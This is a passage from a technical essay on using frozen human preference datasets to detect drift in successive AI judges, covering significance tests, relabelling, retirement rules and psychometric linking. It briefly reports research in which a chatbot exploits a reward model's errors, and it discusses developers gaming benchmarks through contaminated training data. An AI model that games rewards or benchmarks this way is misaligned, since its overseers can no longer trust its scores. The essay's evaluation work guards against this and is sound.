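Both judges are right on 590 pairs and both are wrong on 170. Only the first judge is right on 150, and only the successor on 90. By the paired calculation from the saturation test, the six-point gap has a margin of error of 3.0 points. Treating the scores as separate samples would give 4.0. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such results, compares the 150 with the 90 and gives (150 − 90)/√240 = 3.9. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 9,000 tries.

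Testers should compare each new judge with the first judge as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the scores ran 74%, 72%, 70% and 68%, with similar numbers of differing results in each comparison, every drop would be within the margin of error and go unnoticed, even though the total drop of 6 points is twice that margin. Testers should therefore store every verdict and, where they can, a working copy of the first judge. If a supplier withdraws that judge, they will still have its verdicts on the old pairs but won't be able to run it on new ones.

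Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. When nothing has changed, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a team that plans ten should use a level of 0.5% for each. Continuous monitoring is far worse. When Li reran an ordinary test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

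Li's replacement works like a set of ten bets. For each of five quality ratings, one bet is that the judge has become more lenient and another is that it has become harsher. Each stake starts at 1 and grows or shrinks every time the judge rescores a human-rated response. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected stake stays at 1 however long the monitoring lasts, so the chance that a given stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The chance that any of the ten reaches 100 and raises a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, and in Li's tests it was about 3%.

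### Collecting the new labels

Current annotators judge a sample of the old pairs without seeing the old labels. The sample has to be random. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people judged 23 pairs, including five each from HH-RLHF and RewardBench, but 21 of the pairs were chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them. *JudgeProfile* states that its results don't show how common such disagreement is.

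The same annotators also judge new pairs from recent conversations. Mixing old and new pairs in one session helps keep their standard consistent. Both judges then score the new pairs. Splitting training and test data by date is useful here. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a reward model on 20,160 private pairs and tested it on a public collection gathered later, so the test responses were more advanced than those in the training data.

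New pairs may simply be harder to judge. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching* (2026), an expert compared an AI judge's choices with their own at four stages of a coaching model's training. The two agreed on 90% of pairs at the first stage, 65% at the third and 75% at the last. The researchers attribute the fall to the shrinking difference between the candidate responses, but with 20 pairs per stage and one expert, chance may explain much of it. At least three people should judge each pair, so that testers can see whether annotators also agree with one another less often on the new pairs.

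### Three measurements and what they can show

In the invented example, current annotators relabel a random 500 of the 1,000 sealed pairs. The two judges happen to score 74% and 68% on this sample too. The new majority confirms the old label on 400 pairs and reverses it on 100.

The first judge matches the old label on 310 of the confirmed pairs and 60 of the reversed ones. It matches the new label on the same 310 confirmed pairs and the other 40 reversed pairs, so its score on the new labels is (310 + 40)/500 = 70%. The table shows four of the ways the successor's 340 matches with the old labels could be split between confirmed and reversed pairs. The last three columns list the first judge's score before the successor's.

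| What happened | Successor's matches with old labels | Old pairs, old labels | Old pairs, new labels | New pairs, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge drifted | 280 confirmed, 60 reversed | 74 → 68 | 70 → 64 | 69 → 62 |
| Human standards changed | 320 confirmed, 20 reversed | 74 → 68 | 70 → 80 | 67 → 78 |
| Standards changed, and the judge fails on new content | 320 confirmed, 20 reversed | 74 → 68 | 70 → 80 | 68 → 58 |
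| Unclear | 295 confirmed, 45 reversed | 74 → 68 | 70 → 70 | 68 → 67 |

A drifted judge scores lower than the first judge whichever labels the testers use. It gets 30 fewer pairs right where past and present annotators agree, does no better where they disagree, and scores lower on new content. If annotators' standards have changed instead, the successor does slightly better than the first judge where past and present annotators agree and matches current annotators on 80 of the 100 pairs whose labels reversed, so its lower score on the old labels counts in its favour.

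If the successor's only problem were a failure on new content, both judges would score about 74% on the original labels, and the successor would score lower only on the new pairs. In the table's third case, changed standards explain the six-point fall, and the new pairs show an unrelated weakness.

In the unclear case, the successor does worse on the confirmed pairs and better on the reversed ones. It may have drifted slightly and also adapted to new standards. But its deficit on the 400 confirmed pairs is 3.75 points, with a margin of error of almost five points, so the difference may be due to chance. Relabelling the other 500 sealed pairs would help show whether it is real.

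More labels wouldn't resolve every doubt:

- The new annotators may be different kinds of people from the old ones. Reversed labels would then reflect who did the work, and the first judge's 74% might include points for having learned the original annotators' habits. Only bringing back some of the original annotators, or recruiting new ones in the same way, can separate this from a change in standards.
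- Both judges may score about 60% on the new pairs. If the annotators also agree less often there, the pairs are probably closer contests. If they agree as often as before, the judges share a weakness.
- People may have come to like what the chatbot gives them. Labels from current annotators would then favour a judge that prefers the chatbot's style, exactly as they would if people had changed their minds for independent reasons.

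When both judges score higher on the relabelled pairs, the old labels usually contained random errors. If one in ten labels was wrong, correcting them would raise one judge's score from 74% to 80% and the other's from 68% to 72.5%. The gap would widen from 6 to 7.5 points, which would strengthen the case for drift.

### Retirement rules

The team should write the rules for retiring the dataset before it scores anything, and no rule should depend on how well the newest judge does. Every old preference dataset has faults, so a team disappointed by a score of 68% can always find a reason to discard the dataset. The thresholds below are starting points that a team can adjust before scoring begins.

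| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone trained on the sealed pairs or chose a version by its score on them | Replace the sealed part, and keep its scores only for judges built before the exposure |
| The set covers less than 30% of current cases | Stop citing the score as evidence of overall quality, but keep it as a check on old tasks |
| More than 25% of a tranche's labels contain checkable errors | Drop the tranche for every generation and recompute all the scores |
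| Current guidelines reverse far more labels in a category than a repeat panel does | Report that category separately |
| The set no longer separates leading judges from a known weak one | Retire it |

Before retiring a dataset, the team should run it alongside its replacement for at least two model generations. Otherwise, no model will have scores on both datasets, and the old results can't be linked to the new ones.

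### How examiners link successive tests

Exam boards face the same problem. They have to replace questions that have become known, so a score of 60 on this year's paper doesn't mean the same as 60 on last year's. To fix this, they repeat some questions, called common or anchor items, and use them to put both papers on one scale.

The simplest version uses the Rasch model, in which a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

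1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with ability and difficulty in place of two responses' scores. Here too, only the difference between the two matters, so two papers analysed separately have different zero points. Suppose the items that appear in both papers have an average difficulty of 0.2 in last year's analysis and −0.1 in this year's. Adding 0.3 to all of this year's abilities and difficulties puts both years on the same scale.

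After this adjustment, each common item should be about as difficult as before. If an item's difficulty has changed, it may have leaked, or teachers may have stopped covering its topic. Examiners drop such items from the link and recalculate the adjustment. This fault is an example of differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for people in one group, language or year than for people of equal ability in another.

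Several teams have applied these methods to language models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that scores on the first and second versions of a Hugging Face leaderboard aren't comparable, because the questions changed. The benchmark BIG-Bench appears in some form in both versions, so its questions could be used to link the two sets of scores. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions by having the same models answer every set.

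A link between model generations depends heavily on the choice of common items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested translated benchmarks for items that behave differently from their English originals. It used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, then tested each of the others for a shift. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) checked its anchor selection method on simulated data with planted faulty items. It counted how many of these ended up among the 40 chosen anchors and compared the result with random and perfect selection. A team could run the same check on simulated preference pairs before trusting a link.

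Common items can also misrepresent the rest of a set. Zhang and Yang's newer Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on a small set of anchors, some of them chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. On the wider pool it was only 0.11 stricter, a difference that could have been due to chance. An old scale may also lack items at the level of new models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only items that at least one model in a reference panel passes between 20% and 80% of the time. This leaves few items near the level of a model far outside the panel's range, so the researchers generate new ones and link them to the scale.

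Linking judges has one advantage over linking exams. A pupil who sits two papers a year apart has learned something in between, while a saved model is the same on both occasions. Running ten saved judges on the old and new pairs therefore gives a cleaner link than most examiners can get. But several of the method's assumptions fail for preference data:

- *The right answer stays right.* The answer to a sum doesn't change, but people's preferences can. If standards change on most common pairs at once, the method interprets this as a fall in the judges' ability.
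- *A shifted item is a faulty item.* Suppose 70% of earlier judges but only 20% of equally able current ones match the label on an evasive refusal. An examiner would drop the pair. For a preference dataset, it may be the best evidence that standards have changed, so testers should move it to a separate list and have people look at it.
- *One ability explains the results.* Judges that are good at helpfulness may be bad at harmlessness, and ten judges can rank differently on old and new pairs. Each kind of task needs its own link.
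- *Abler test-takers do better on every item.* On a mislabelled pair, a better judge is more likely to miss the recorded answer.
- *The test-takers are many and independent.* Exam boards have thousands of pupils. A team may have a few dozen judges, many built on the same base model.

The method still helps identify possible leakage. If a few common pairs become much easier for a new judge while the rest don't, those few are the first to look for in its training data.

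### Fixed human data inside the training loop

Fixed data can also be mixed into training to keep a model from drifting when it learns from its own output. Most of the theory is about this use. Ferbach and colleagues analysed a loop that trains only on selected outputs, in which a model loses its variety, and another that also mixes in samples from a fixed reference distribution, such as real images, in every round.

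Suppose each selected output is chosen from K candidates, and the training data contain λ parts selected output to one part reference data. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference distribution, a measure of how different the two are, never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). This condition means that selected output makes up less than 1/K of the data, so with four candidates more than three quarters must be reference data. Average reward still ends up higher than at the start. In the image experiment where selection alone had amplified the reward model's biases, adding two real images for every selected one kept the ten image categories roughly even.

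Later papers change one assumption at a time. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) lets people's preferences differ and again finds that reference data have a steadying effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data isn't enough when some people deliberately make bad selections. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies models that also train on one another's output, where the data selected for one model can affect how well another matches its own users. *The Alignment Game* (2025) has a model's owner and the public take turns selecting data, and shows that small differences between them can change the long-run result. It assumes that preferences never change, which it lists as a limitation.

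Wei and colleagues drop that assumption and let preferences move slightly towards the model's output in every round. In their image experiment without reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. With 90% real images in every round, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

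The proof covers much less than the experiment. It guarantees a single outcome only if selected output makes up a small enough share of the data, and at the strength of preference used in the experiment, that limit is less than one item in ten billion. The researchers say their bounds describe the worst case. In a further test, they tried to keep each of four rare categories at 8% or more of the output. This failed when an even mix of real images made up half the training data, but succeeded when a mix weighted towards the rare categories made up only a third. The content of the reference data can therefore matter more than the amount, although each result comes from a single run.

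In these papers the reference data are examples of content, whereas a preference dataset contains judgements about content. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) is the closest work on models that judge content. It studies a reward model that its developers retrain on responses from the chatbot it guides. The chatbot exploits the reward model's errors, and feedback on the resulting low-quality, high-reward responses reinforces them. The proposed remedy changes how the chatbot is trained and doesn't use a fixed human dataset. None of this work shows that adding HH-RLHF to every round of reward-model training would prevent drift.

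Ferbach and colleagues' bound also holds when the reference data come from the first model's own output, so a training loop can be perfectly stable around a bad starting point. Data kept only for measurement don't stabilize training, but a team can use them to detect when it has gone wrong. The same pairs can't serve both purposes, because training on them raises the score whether or not the judge has improved. A team that wants both should split its human labels at the start, move test pairs into training only after retiring them from testing, and never move training pairs into the test set.

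### Public or private

Private preference pairs are much harder to train on than public ones. Zhilin Wang argues in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that public pairs also favor developers who hide their training data. Developers who publish their data have little to gain from gaming a benchmark because outsiders can search that data, while those who keep it private can game the benchmark with less risk. Wang compares this to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and honest sellers leave. Flagging contaminated models could make this worse by giving developers another reason to hide their data. Wang suggests marking every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, and keeping some benchmarks private.

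Publishing a dataset lets outsiders find its faults. Researchers discovered that HH-RLHF had doubtful labels and harmful responses chosen as "harmless" because anyone could read the pairs. If the dataset had been private, its owner might still be reporting scores on it. A private dataset is also not fully private when a supplier hosts the judge, since every run sends the supplier the prompts and responses, though not the labels.

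A dataset's owner can get most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the annotators' instructions and a random tenth of the labelled pairs, then letting an outside auditor read the rest. Publishing a cryptographic checksum of the full file would let the auditor confirm years later that nobody had altered it.

### Frozen or refreshed

Refreshing a set means replacing its old pairs or labels with current ones, so that it reflects today's work and standards. But once the pairs change, a rise from 74% last year to 76% this year could mean either that the judge improved or that the new pairs were easier. Every refresh also requires choosing prompts, annotators and instructions, and the people choosing have usually seen how the current judge performs.

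A more serious objection to refreshing the dataset is that new labels can hide the drift they should detect. Suppose a chatbot gradually becomes more flattering, its users get used to this, and the judge's ratings shift with theirs. The judge scores 75% every year against newly collected labels, but 75%, 72%, 69% and 66% against the first year's labels. Only the scores against the frozen labels show that the standard has moved.

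In the extreme case of Wei and colleagues' model, an AI system without reference data can end up producing a single kind of output, and people's preferences shift completely to match it. People would then give that output the highest possible reward. No sample of current opinion, however large or careful, could reveal what had been lost, because the only remaining evidence would be labels from before the change.

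The old labels aren't necessarily right. People may have good reasons for changing their minds, and a judge that applies 2022's standards may serve them badly. Li wants the human-rated set refreshed for this reason, but this justifies adding current labels, not overwriting the old ones. With both sets, a team can see that standards have moved and decide whether it approves, which it can't do with the refreshed labels alone.

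### One set or several

A single set gives one number, so nobody can choose the most flattering of several. But one number isn't enough to tell a drifted judge from changed standards or unfamiliar content. Using several sets makes this possible, but it costs more, produces more false alarms and tempts people to emphasise whichever result they like. Naming the main comparison in advance removes most of that temptation.

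A team can combine freezing with new content by using dated batches. It keeps the original set, adds a batch of new pairs each year, freezes that batch on arrival and reports results for each batch separately. With 500 new pairs and 500 relabelled old ones a year, each judged by three people, this takes 3,000 judgements, or about 100 hours at two minutes each. After three years the team can compare judges on four sets of pairs from known dates, and can distinguish a judge that has declined only on older material from one that has declined on everything.
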